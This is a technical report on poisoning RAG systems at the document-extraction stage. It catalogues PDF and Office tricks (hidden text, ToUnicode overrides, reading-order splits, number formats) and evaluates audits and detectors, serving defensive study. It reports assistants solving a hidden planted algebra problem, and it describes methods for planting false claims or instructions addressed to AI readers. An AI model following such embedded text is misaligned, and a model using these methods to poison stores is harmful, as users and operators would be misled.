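# Data poisoning during document extraction in RAG systems: filtering inputs and keeping detectors current

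## How documents become text a model reads, and what it means to poison them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a store of documents. The system searches the store for the passages that best match a user's question and copies them into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to Facebook's AI research team in 2020. It is now used in customer-support assistants, company search tools and workplace copilots. Software usually has to extract a document's text before it can go into the store, and whoever made the file has a good deal of control over what comes out. Data poisoning at this stage means using an ordinary-looking document to plant text that leads the model to a wrong answer or an unwanted action.

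A small experiment from November 2026 shows the gap between what a page displays and what software extracts from it, which makes this possible. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDF versions of an Algebra II quiz that look identical, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second file also contained extractable text that does not appear on the page: a sixth algebra problem, a request that any AI solver identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. Two of the visible questions were also in reverse order in the underlying text. Howard gave each file, in a fresh session, to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

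With the first file, both assistants solved only the five problems and the challenge. With the second, both also solved the sixth problem correctly, although they had noticed something odd. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra item was in the PDF's text layer but missing from the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as document content, then solved the problem anyway. Neither complied with the signature request, reproduced the film line, or visibly answered the question about its identity, and both kept the questions in their printed order. The hidden algebra problem succeeded where the stranger requests failed, probably because it resembled the work the user had asked for.

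Howard ran each assistant once on each file, which produced four answer sheets, too few to estimate a failure rate. Howard also had no control over how either assistant processed the PDF. The files were attached to a chat, where the assistants could apparently tell the text layer from the printed page. A model that answers from a document store rarely can, because of how documents enter the store.

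### From file to stored passage

When a supplier's price list arrives as a PDF at a company whose staff use an internal assistant, an ingestion pipeline prepares it for use in answers. The pipeline fetches the file, extracts and cleans its text, splits the text into pieces, then embeds and indexes them. These steps run offline, before anyone asks a question. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) also separates indexing from answering.

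**Fetch.** A program copies the file from a mailbox, a shared drive or a website. The copy keeps every byte, including parts that no viewer displays, but tends to lose context such as who sent the file, what the covering email said about it and whether a colleague had already rejected it. The operator chooses which sources to read and can store some of this context as metadata, but anyone who can edit a file at its source also has influence. Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing RAG* that when a system scrapes its material, an attacker can change the documents at their source without touching the system's document store.

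**Extract.** The extractor, also called a parser or data loader, turns the file into text. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Office documents, divides this job into three decisions. Selection is deciding which parts of the file to read and which of them count as visible. Interpretation is deciding whether to apply display rules, such as the number format that determines how a stored value looks on screen. Serialization is deciding the order in which to write out content that a page arranges in two dimensions. For the price list, an extractor that reads down the columns will write all the product names and then all the prices, which may lose the link between a product and its price. Colour, type size and position, which help a person tell headings from footnotes, mostly disappear as well.

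Whoever writes the file has more influence at this step than at any other. The operator picks the extractor but often knows little about the files it reads. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026), a study of PDFs, points out that people who use the finished system do not normally see the extractor's output. The choice of extractor matters even without an attacker. *PIXELRAG* (2026), which compares screenshots of web pages with extracted text, found a difference of nearly 10 percentage points between the two strongest ways of parsing the pages on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Operators could instead render each page as an image and have a vision model read it, but Li puts text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and extracted text is easier to divide and search.

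The **cleaning** step uses rules to remove repeated headers, navigation menus, stray characters and anything else the operator has listed. It is the first step at which the operator can deliberately remove attacker text. The rules can also remove something a reader needed, and they leave any text they don't match unchanged.

**Split.** The pipeline cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size, in that large chunks blur the central point and small ones break up the meaning. Splitting also separates text from its context, so a note on page one saying that the prices have expired may end up in a different chunk from the prices on page four. The operator sets the chunk size, and an attacker usually does not know it. *Confundo* (2026) shows that a cut in the wrong place can fragment planted text and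 make it less likely to be retrieved. But such cuts happen by chance and are a poor defence, since *Confundo* is itself a method for writing poison that holds up in practical pipelines.

**Embed.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The vector keeps the subject and much of the meaning but loses the exact wording, and it does not show whether a statement is true. An outsider can influence the vector only through the words in the chunk.

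**Index.** The database stores the vector with the chunk's text. When an employee later asks what a part costs, the system embeds the question, finds the chunks with the closest vectors, may re-rank them, and places the top few in the model's prompt with the question. Standard deployments generally assume that these passages are trustworthy, according to *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks that need only one planted document. Neither the model nor the employee has the original page to compare them with, and the employee may never have heard of the file.

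### Three kinds of harm

The first kind comes from extraction divergence, which is any difference in content, value or order between the extracted text and the human view. The human view is what a person sees on opening the file normally. Li writes the human view of a file *f* as H_R(*f*), where R is the application that displays it, and the extractor's output as E(*f*). The human view depends on R because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may show the same file differently.

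Most divergences, such as a lost page number, do no damage. Liu and Ming give a test for the ones that do. Let V(D) be the set of claims visible in document D, and X_e(D) the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. The extraction is sound if X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if X_e(D) omits nothing from V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. An attacker can therefore insert, contradict or remove a claim, and removal leaves no suspicious text for a filter to find.

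An embedded instruction, which much of the literature calls indirect prompt injection, is text placed in a document to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Howard describes the failure as giving authority to content that should be treated as data. The risk grows with what the model can do. Ammann and colleagues single out systems whose model can call other software, where following an embedded instruction can have effects well beyond a bad answer.

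People outside computer security already hide instructions to AI in documents. Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, says that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais in May 2026 over an instruction to AI in white letters on a white background. It also says that *Nature* had earlier found 18 computer science preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, some demanding a positive review and others asking the reviewer to overlook the paper's flaws. The preprints listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (August 2026) describes a court filing with a hidden line asking any AI model that read it to favour the person who filed it. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports that a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant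 without a lawyer for similar hidden text. These reports concern documents sent to courts and journals, not RAG stores, but a store that indexes filings or preprints would take in the same files.

A poisoned passage needs neither concealment nor commands. It is a false statement, in plain sight, that someone has planted so that the system retrieves it for certain questions and repeats it. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define the attack formally. The attacker adds a set of documents D_poi to the knowledge base D, which gives D′ = D ∪ D_poi. The attack on a question q* succeeds if the retriever R returns at least one of the planted documents:

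R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

That definition covers only retrieval. Mu and colleagues also require the retrieved text to override what the model already knows and produce the attacker's answer. Their stricter definition is closer to what an operator cares about, since a model may retrieve a false passage and disregard it.

The price list can serve for all three.

| Harm | What the attacker does with the price list | What would expose it |
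|---|---|---|
| Extraction divergence | The page shows a price of €40 and the extracted text gives €400 | Comparing the text with the rendered page |
| Embedded instruction | A line asks the assistant to recommend this supplier | Comparing the text with what the user asked for |
| Poisoned passage | Page and text both state, falsely, that a rival's part is under recall | Comparing the statement with other sources |

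One file can do several of these at once. Divergence concerns how text gets into the store, while the other two concern what the text says, so the same carrier (a hidden span, an image description, a speaker note) may deliver a command or a falsehood. Li's attacks contain no instructions and only change what the document appears to state, so a detector that looks for commands won't catch them. According to the OECD's AI policy navigator, the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate classes. Ammann and colleagues also separate them, as "knowledge corruption" and "indirect prompt injection".

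"Data poisoning" also has an older meaning, which is tampering with the examples a model learns from. That kind of attack alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it affects every system that uses the model. Poisoning a RAG store leaves the weights, the retriever and the generator unchanged. This is easier for the attacker, who only needs to add a document, but it is also easier for the operator to fix. The operator has to work out which chunks are bad, which is the hard part, and can then delete them so that later answers no longer draw on them, without retraining the model.

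### Who the attacker is

The rest of this report assumes an attacker who controls only a file. Li specifies that the attacker decides the document's content and structure but cannot control the extractor, the system prompt, the model or the application. The file is valid and opens normally. Liu and Ming specify that the attacker does not write the user's question either. Crashing the parser, breaking into the database and tampering with the embedding model are different problems with different defences.

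Such an attacker can introduce documents by many routes. *DenialRAG* lists public ones, including Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and manipulated search rankings, and private ones, such as company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party knowledge. Li adds email attachments, template sites and shared drives, and Liu and Ming list the uploads, invoices, contracts and compliance submissions that companies routinely receive. A web crawler records an outside address, but an attachment that an employee saves to a shared drive enters the store looking like the employee's own document.

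Good provenance does not prove that a file is harmless. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of stores that take in documents continuously, assumes an attacker who controls a source the operator has already approved. It cites an earlier result on numerical claims, in which an insider with valid signing credentials made a defence based on provenance alone no better than having no defence. The study's attacker supplies between 0.1% and 5% of incoming items, can observe what the system retrieves, and may tune the text against the retriever and any known lightweight check on incoming items. An attack tuned to the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

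How much an attacker needs to know about the target depends on the manipulation. Li found that some manipulations carry over from one common extractor to another, while changes to reading order are more reliable when the attacker can predict how the target reads the page. Even careful users can be victims. Li considers the danger greatest where one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output, as in résumé screening, where applicants already hide text that only the AI screener reads. Shared document stores also separate these two roles by design.

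### An early measurement, and the numbers used to report one

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (July 2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, measured how easily poisoning works at the extraction stage. They sorted knowledge-based poisoning into nine attack types and built a toolkit of 19 techniques, in two families, for Word, HTML and PDF files. Content obfuscation alters visible text, for instance with invisible or look-alike characters, so that the extractor passes on something different from what a person reads. Content injection adds text that a person cannot see. The attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time across 357 scenarios with five popular data loaders. The team also reported high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service. They presented the work at AISec 2025, a workshop on AI and security, according to the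 study's code repository, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*. The repository also offers a file scanner and a sanitiser.

The 74.4% is an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended output. It is an average over combinations the researchers chose, but an attacker who learns which technique works against a particular loader will use that one every time. The figure is evidence that loaders in mid-2025 did little to stop such files, but operators would still have to test the loader they use.

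A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels a document or chunk as suspicious. Judging one takes two more measures: recall, the share of malicious items it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose 1,000 documents arrive in a week, 20 of them malicious, and the detector flags 15 of the malicious documents and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even with a 5% false positive rate, more than three quarters of the 64 flagged documents a person has to review are harmless. If only two of the 1,000 documents were malicious, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms to catch one or two attacks.

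If the pipeline blocks everything the detector flags, the five malicious documents it missed still enter the store. Each of the 20 malicious documents had one target question, and when someone asks all 20 questions, four of the answers are what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 4/20, or 20%. An evaluator who counted only the malicious documents that reached the store would report 4/5, or 80%, for the same week.

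## Testing what the extractor reads in PDF files

PDF is a sensible format to test first because companies exchange more documents in it than in any other format. A PDF also stores the look of a page separately from the information software uses to recover its text, so an attacker can change the text that software extracts without changing how the page looks.

### Two paths through the same page

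A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A text command specifies a font, a position and a string of character codes. Each code is a number that points to an entry in the font. To display the page, a viewer looks up the glyph (the shape the font draws) for each code and paints it at the given position. This works even if the file doesn't record which letter the shape stands for.

An extractor starts from the same codes but looks for Unicode characters, the standard numbers that computers use for letters and symbols. Liu and Ming set out the order of the search:

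1. If the font contains a ToUnicode table, the extractor uses the character listed there for the code.
2. Without that table, it takes the glyph's name from the font's encoding table and looks the name up in the Adobe Glyph List, which pairs names with characters.
3. Without any encoding information, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

Libraries handle missing or ambiguous entries differently, so two extractors can return different text from the same file. Some extractors also support ActualText, a field that attaches replacement text to a stretch of the page. They return that replacement instead of the text the character codes map to.

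ISO 32000, the PDF standard, does not require extracted text to match the glyphs drawn on the page. This separation, which predates language models, lets people search, copy and listen to documents set in unusual fonts. Many legitimate files also contain invisible text. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the PDF Association, lists metadata, accessibility features and scanned documents as examples. Because a scan is a picture, scanning software often adds a background layer of text produced by optical character recognition (OCR). That layer can contain errors even without an attacker, and *Extract Text from a PDF*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source extractor pypdf, warns that the library cannot detect them.

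Extraction can also lose formatting that the reader sees. In a PDF, a strikethrough is a line drawn across the letters. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested plain text extraction on 126 formatting cues such as strikethrough and highlighting. The extractor found the words in 107 cases and the formatting in none. A price that the supplier had crossed out would enter the store looking like a current one.

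### Four families of divergence

Liu and Ming catalogue 25 ways to make the two paths disagree, which they call extraction gaps, and sort them into four families.

Semantic override, which covers three gaps, changes the text that software extracts from visible letters. In one example, the font still draws an R for a certain character code, but an altered ToUnicode entry makes the extractor return an A wherever that code occurs. In another, the page shows the word SAFE, but an ActualText field supplies FRAUD.

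Hidden text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. The text may be white on white, transparent, too small to read, outside the page area, under an image or on a layer that is switched off. In one gap, the text is drawn in a mode that paints neither the inside nor the outline of the letters, so an extractor that doesn't check the mode returns text that readers can't see on the page.

The three reading-order splits keep every word visible. Suppose a page shows six items in two columns, which a person reads across the rows as A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column first, an extractor that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F.

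The remaining eight splits are font-decoding splits, which depend on missing or unusual font information. A font without a ToUnicode table might draw ABC while the glyph names in its encoding table spell CAB, and an extractor that falls back on the names returns CAB. Gaps in a font's metadata can also lead some extractors to return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters where the page shows English letters.

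Only the second family needs text that the reader cannot see. The other three change the characters that software extracts from visible text, or their order, so a filter that deletes invisible text has no effect on them. Extracted text can differ from what the reader sees in Office documents in similar ways, as Li found with hidden text and image descriptions in Word.

### How 532 test groups became 25 gaps

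Liu and Ming started from the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables listing the objects and fields that the PDF standard allows. They used a language model to search the tables for places where two reasonable programs might behave differently. They treated the results as hypotheses, built small PDFs to test them, and ended up with 532 groups of test files.

They ran every file through several open-source PDF engines. In 154 groups, at least two engines produced different images or different text. They kept the 72 groups in which the text differed, since a difference in images alone would not change what a text-based pipeline stores. Many of these were variants of the same problem, so they merged groups with the same output and cause. They kept a case in the catalogue only if the page looked the same each time, the extractor returned text that differed from the page, and one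 main mechanism explained the difference. Of the 25 remaining cases, 14 had no close counterpart in the earlier work they surveyed.

Liu and Ming do not present the catalogue as complete. It includes only the mechanisms they identified from the tables and the open-source engines, so an operator who passes all 25 tests has ruled out only those 25 mechanisms.

### Results on 16 processing stacks

Liu and Ming next made a single-page PDF containing a canary for each gap and ran the files through 16 processing stacks, the combinations of software that turn a PDF into text. Ten of the stacks can both display a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming could compare the text from each with its own picture of the page. The other six only extract text. All 16 exposed some of the gaps, meaning that their output contained the canary or other wrong text that had been predicted.

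| Gaps exposed, of 25 | Programs that display and extract | Text pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 22 | PDFium (22) | pypdf (20) |
| 15 to 19 | MuPDF (19), PDF Expert (19), PDFBox (18), Poppler (17), Foxit (16), PDF.js (15) | Docling (18), PDFMiner (17), Unstructured (17) |
| 9 to 12 | Xpdf (12), Ghostscript (11), Adobe Acrobat (9) | OpenDataLoader (11), LlamaParse (10) |

A low number is partly misleading. Acrobat's nine excludes several font-decoding files because its text export failed on them, and an operator would also get no text from a legitimate file with the same kind of font. The totals also don't show which gaps are open. All six text pipelines followed an altered ToUnicode table, but none followed ActualText. All ten display programs extracted fully transparent text, but only three extracted text placed outside the page.

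### Seven commercial services, and why the model matters less than the stack

Liu and Ming tested whether wrong text changes answers by putting each gap into a realistic one-page document and sending it to seven commercial services through their official APIs in March 2026. Some documents were short news stories with an extra claim in the extracted text, which the model had to summarize. With others, the model had to give a short fact. For example, one page displayed the review code LARK-27, and the extracted text added the suffix XQ9. The attack succeeded if the model reported the extra claim or gave the altered code.

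Every service was vulnerable, with the number of exposed gaps ranging from 12 of 25 in Gemini 3 to 21 in GPT-5.4. A gap counted as exposed if it worked even once in ten calls, but 65 of the 69 exposed combinations of gap and service in the summary tests worked in at least eight of the ten, as did 96 of 100 in the question tests. Ten calls are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely.

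The control runs make it unlikely that the models invented the false claims. Liu and Ming removed the gap from each document, kept the visible page and the question, and ran all 36 pairings of gap and task five times on each of the seven services. None of these 1,260 runs produced the attacker's claim or answer.

Several comparisons suggest that exposure depends mostly on the software in front of the model:

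- GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three of the four missing gaps involved text that was off the page, tiny or flattened to zero height.
- Three Anthropic models of different size and ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exposed exactly the same 15 gaps.
- Gemini 3 exposed 12 gaps through its API and none in its web chat when the document had one page. Sonnet 4.6 went the other way, from 15 in the API to 19 in web chat.
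- In Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on one's own computer, Liu and Ming looked directly at the text that the program had put in the prompt. It contained the wrong text for 16 and 17 gaps, before any model had read it.

The Azure result is the most direct evidence because the model is nominally the same on both routes. Changing the route doesn't always change the result, though. Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 gaps through Amazon's Bedrock as well. The drop from 21 gaps with GPT-5.4 to 18 with GPT-5.5 is less direct evidence because OpenAI had also changed the model, although the three gaps that closed were the same three geometric ones that Azure blocks. Operators should not expect upgrading to a stronger model to fix extraction.

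Many of these models probably received an image of the true page. OpenAI's *File inputs*, Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding* all describe APIs that extract a PDF's text and pass it to the model along with an image of each page. OpenAI lets the user choose how detailed the images are, but the model receives the extracted text at every setting. Giving the model page images is therefore not enough to protect it when its prompt also contains the extracted text.

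These tests sent single documents straight to a model. In a RAG system, the planted text must also survive splitting and be retrieved, so the counts measure what can get into a store but do not predict how many answers an attacker would change.

### Auditing an extractor with canaries

The same method works on an operator's own pipeline, and Liu and Ming have released their test files. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026) shows how little is needed to begin. The company put several kinds of invisible text into one PDF and ran it through 13 parser configurations. Only one, LLMWhisperer in its form mode, kept out everything hidden by colour, transparency, clipping or an overlying image. Small changes in set-up also mattered. Version 1.5 of a parser named LiteParse returned microscopic text and version 2.0 dropped it, and Docling's two backends differed on the same point. An audit therefore has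 to cover the exact configuration in use:

1. Write down the extractor, its version, its backend and every option, including whether OCR is on.
2. Prepare one page per mechanism. Each should have ordinary visible text and a different canary, so that a string in the output identifies the mechanism that let it through. Make a matching control page without the mechanism.
3. Open every page in several viewers and confirm that the canary is invisible. For a reading-order or font-decoding test, record the visible text exactly, because the wrong output will be a rearrangement or a corruption of it.
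4. Send the files through the production pipeline. Save the text after extraction, after cleaning and after splitting, which shows whether a later step removes what the extractor lets in.
5. Sort each result into one of four outcomes: the canary appeared, the visible text came out correctly, predictable wrong text came out, or the text went missing. Only correct visible text is a pass.
6. Repeat the tests with the canary on the last page of a long file, with the canary attached to a visible word, and inside a typical company document. Some filters and services behave differently in these conditions.
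7. Run the whole set again after any change to the extractor or its settings.

Step 6 guards against a result that holds only for artificial test pages. Liu and Ming moved their first 14 gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked, and at least one of the six text pipelines recovered each marker. A page with a crossed-out price and a page whose text exists only as an image are also worth adding, since either can cause a wrong answer without an attacker.

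### Identifying an unknown parser

Auditors often have to assess a service without knowing what software reads its files. Each parser makes its own characteristic errors, so its output can identify it. Liu and Ming made a four-page file that combined four gaps, involving ToUnicode overrides, reading order and two kinds of font decoding. The extracted strings distinguished all 16 stacks.

For LangChain, a popular framework that lets developers choose among several PDF loaders, two files were enough to distinguish seven loaders. One adds the hidden suffix XQ9 to the visible code LARK-27. The other displays ABC in a font with misleading glyph names. Five of the loaders gave these results:

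| Loader | Hidden suffix | Misleading glyph names |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The three glyph names, written out |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The three glyph names, written out |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | No text |

To use the method on a live service, an auditor uploads the files, asks the model to repeat the short string on each page, and compares the answers with results from known parsers. A match is less certain on a live service because the service may clean the text, switch to OCR or use a newer version of the library, so Liu and Ming treat it as evidence about a family of parsers. They found one case in Kimi's web chat where the answer did not fit the parser named in the product's visible trace. Even an uncertain match indicates which gaps are likely to be open. An attacker who can query the service can get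 the same information, so keeping the extractor's name secret offers little protection.

### Comparing the defences

Operators can filter hidden text during extraction, read the page as an image, compare that image with the extracted text, or scan the file's structure for suspicious features. The tool in *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) compares the image with the extracted text. Liu and Ming tested examples of the other approaches and wrote their own scanner. The published figures come from different files and computers, so they can be compared only roughly.

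| Defence | What it caught or blocked | False alarms | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDataLoader's built-in filter | 3 of 11 hidden-text gaps | No published figure | Runs during extraction |
| Rendering every page and reading the image | All 25 gaps in Gemini's web chat, up to 80 pages | No published figure; OCR misreadings instead | Over 20 seconds per PDF with OCR |
| PhantomLint | Hidden prompts in 113 of 113 real documents | 3 in 3,257 papers (0.092%) | 68 seconds per paper |
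| Liu and Ming's static scanner | All 25 gaps, on the files it was designed for | Up to 6.81% of papers for one family | Under 0.3 seconds per PDF |

Hidden-text filters take few resources to run, but they can remove less than advertised. OpenDataLoader says it automatically removes transparent, zero-size and off-page text. In the configuration Liu and Ming tested, it removed near-zero-size text, text of zero height and text on switched-off layers, but let transparent and off-page text through. A later version may do better, which the audit would show. Other filters work only when the operator turns them on. According to LlamaIndex's *Ignore Options*, LlamaParse skips hidden text when the request includes the option to do so. The size of the hidden passage can also matter. Kimi's service mostly suppressed hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but a hidden suffix on the same line as a visible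 code often reached the answer.

A stricter filter that removes all invisible text also removes a scan's OCR layer, which may be the only text in the file. The operator then has to run OCR again or keep a layer that nobody has checked against the scanned image.

**Rendering** turns each page into an image and takes the text from the image alone. White, transparent and off-page text mostly disappears, ToUnicode tables and font names no longer matter, and the reading order comes from the layout. Liu and Ming consider this the best protection against attacks on the text layer, as long as the service renders every page.

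Gemini's web chat shows why that condition matters. Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the page with the attack. The service exposed 0 of 25 gaps at 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of 25 at 120 pages, including every semantic override and every hidden-text gap. The user saw no sign of the change. Liu and Ming infer that the service switches to text extraction for long documents, probably to save money, and an attacker could exploit the switch by making the document longer.

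Anthropic's chat product has a similar limit. According to *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Leaving out the images saves tokens, the units by which providers measure and charge for the text a model processes. For a three-page PDF on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic estimates about 1,000 tokens for text extraction alone and about 7,000 when the model also receives the page images. A RAG operator has an advantage over a chat service because the pipeline can render a document and run OCR once, on arrival, then reuse the text for every later question. At 20 seconds each, rendering and OCR for 10,000 PDFs would take one machine a little over two days.

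OCR can also read text that people don't see. Murray found that Tesseract, a common OCR program, could read almost-white letters on a white background, and had to blur low-contrast areas to stop it. Conversely, *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that tools that look only at embedded text may miss an attack that appears only in the rendered pixels. This report later covers attacks on vision models that read the page.

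**PhantomLint** uses rendering more sparingly. It splits the document into blocks of text and checks each block for wording similar to a short list of phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions or give a positive review. It renders and runs OCR only on the parts of the page where a block matches. It then lists the words in the extracted text that are missing from the OCR result, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious phrase. A paper that openly discusses prompt injection passes because its examples are visible. In a test on six documents with visible prompts, the tool flagged none.

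The false alarm rate is very low, largely because the tool only compares blocks that match its phrase list. All three false alarms came from OCR failures next to text that resembled a prompt. If the tool compared every block, it would encounter many more OCR failures, and the rate would very likely rise. The perfect recall also calls for caution. Murray collected most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases commonly used in hidden prompts, so the test mainly measures how well the tool finds familiar wording in new files. With the default list, a hidden false price would probably not match any phrase, so the tool would never compare that block with the page. Reading-order splits are even harder to detect, because the comparison checks for missing words and a rearranged line has none.

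The static scanner inspects the file without rendering it, looking for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, unpainted letters, switched-off layers and fonts without proper Unicode tables. It scored 25 out of 25, but Liu and Ming wrote each rule for the gap it detects, so this result is a check that the rules work. On seven samples from another toolkit, it flagged five. It missed one that used metadata and one that used invisible Unicode characters, neither of which it was built to find.

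False alarms depend heavily on the kind of document. Among 5,000 PDFs from the web, the scanner reported semantic overrides in 0.46% and font-decoding problems in 0.24%. Among 4,722 academic papers, it reported semantic overrides in only 0.02% but font-decoding problems in 6.81%, or about 320 papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the font findings and found them all harmless. Most came from files made with TeX, a typesetting system common in science. The review committee of the IEEE security conference that accepted the study was also concerned that the scanner's rules are fixed, so an operator cannot trade some recall for fewer false alarms, and that a file with a suspicious structure may be safe to use.

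For this reason Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to sort files on arrival, then rendering and comparing the ones it flags. This limits the slow step to a small share of the documents. The comparison should cover all the extracted text, including its order and numbers, not just passages that look like instructions. Uploads from unknown senders may justify rendering every page regardless of what the scanner finds. The pipeline should record which route each file takes and withhold any document that falls back to plain text extraction because of its length, a timeout or an error.

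## Testing what the extractor reads in Office documents

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files separate text from appearance even more than PDFs do. A .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive of XML files, called parts, in the Office Open XML format. In a spreadsheet, one part holds the cell values, another holds their display formats, and others hold comments and charts. Excel combines the parts into the sheet a person sees. An extractor would have to follow the same rules to get the same result, but the specification is more than 5,000 pages long and most extractors follow only some of it.

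Li treats the default view in each application as the human view, which means print layout in Word, the sheet in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint. An extractor's output can differ from that view because of what the extractor selects, how it interprets stored values, or the order in which it writes the text. Office files can also carry embedded instructions, including the self-copying kind described in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), but none of Li's examples does.

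### Selection, interpretation and serialization

Errors of **selection** can remove text that a person sees. One of Li's test files is a pump manual whose footer gives the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi. Word stores footers in separate parts, so an extractor that reads only the main text drops the limit. Every sentence in the model's summary can then be correct, and the reader has no sign that the limit is missing.

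An extractor can also return text that does not appear on the page. Word lets an author mark text as hidden, and Li used this setting to put a false claim of SOC 2 Type II certification, a security credential, into a compliance report. Common extractors return the claim as ordinary text.

Li's budget spreadsheet shows an error of **interpretation**. Cell B9 stores 1,000,000, but the sheet displays $1,000. The cell's style number points to a number format in another part of the file, and that format ends in a comma, which makes Excel divide the displayed number by a thousand. Microsoft's *Number format codes in Excel for Mac* gives the example of 12000 displayed as 12 and explains that the stored value doesn't change. A manager may approve a budget of $1,000 while an extractor that skips the format gives the model 1,000,000.

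Li put a cell like this through seven spreadsheet extractors. Six returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit, returned $1,000. Comparing the extracted number with the stored one would not reveal the discrepancy, because they match. The same error can occur in legitimate spreadsheets. If a column headed "$ thousands" uses this format, the extractor puts the full amount under that heading, and a model that applies the heading will overstate the amount a thousandfold.

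Switching to Tika solves only part of the problem. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested number formats that display fixed text instead of a value or make the cell appear blank. All eight spreadsheet tools they tested, including Tika, returned the stored value. A likely reason is that Apache POI's *DataFormatter*, the kind of component that applies Excel formats for Tika, falls back to a plain number when it cannot parse a format, according to its documentation.

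Formulas cause a similar problem because a cell stores both the formula and its last saved result. In one of Liu and colleagues' files, Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299, but an extractor that cannot calculate formulas returns the planted saved result, 92,874.

**Serialization** can put the right words in the wrong order. PowerPoint files specify where each text box goes but not the order in which to read them. Extractors commonly either follow the order in which the file lists the boxes or sort them by exact height on the slide, so that a box less than a pixel higher than its neighbour comes first. Li arranged three boxes side by side on a contract slide so that both rules fail. A person sees a single line that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but both rules return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who covers the other's losses.

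An extractor can also read harmless presentations in the wrong order. *Script-to-Slide Grounding* (2026), a study of automatic video lectures, notes that the stored order can depend on the sequence in which someone edited the slide.

An extractor also has to join pieces of text, because Word stores a paragraph as a series of runs. All six Word extractors that Li tested joined neighbouring runs without a gap. If a hidden run containing "un" comes before the visible word "authorized", the output is "unauthorized". A filter that looks for strange wording would not flag this, because "unauthorized" is an ordinary word.

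### What ten extractors add and drop

Castagnaro and colleagues tested Word files in 2025, but not Excel or PowerPoint. Li's 2026 study examined ten widely used extractors across all three formats. Li first analyzed their source code to find every element in a file that an extractor could read. For python-pptx, a PowerPoint library, a standard code search found two such elements, while Li's method found 179. Because source code doesn't show what an extractor returns, Li then put canaries in the places that can hold text, which the study calls channels, and searched each extractor's output for the canaries.

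Li found 31 channels where at least one extractor's output differed from the human view:

| Format | Returned text a person cannot see | Dropped text a person can see |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

Every extractor got at least one channel wrong. Markitdown, Microsoft's converter for language models, returned nine kinds of invisible PowerPoint text, including hidden slides, speaker notes and text placed off the slide. Python-docx, a Word library, dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

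An operator has to test an extractor for missing text as well as added text. Liu and colleagues tested 21 ways to make an Office file's extracted text differ from its display. Markitdown let through 17 of them, and python-docx let through only one of the eight that apply to Word. Python-docx looks safest when only hidden text is counted, but that is partly because it reads so little. It would miss the pump's pressure limit.

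All eight spreadsheet tools in Liu and colleagues' study returned the same wrong values for some number formats, so agreement between extractors is not a good test either. Changing the Word extractor can greatly change which attacks work, while changing the spreadsheet extractor usually has less effect. Most spreadsheet tools read hidden cells. The text conversion in *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial spreadsheets, also keeps hidden rows and columns.

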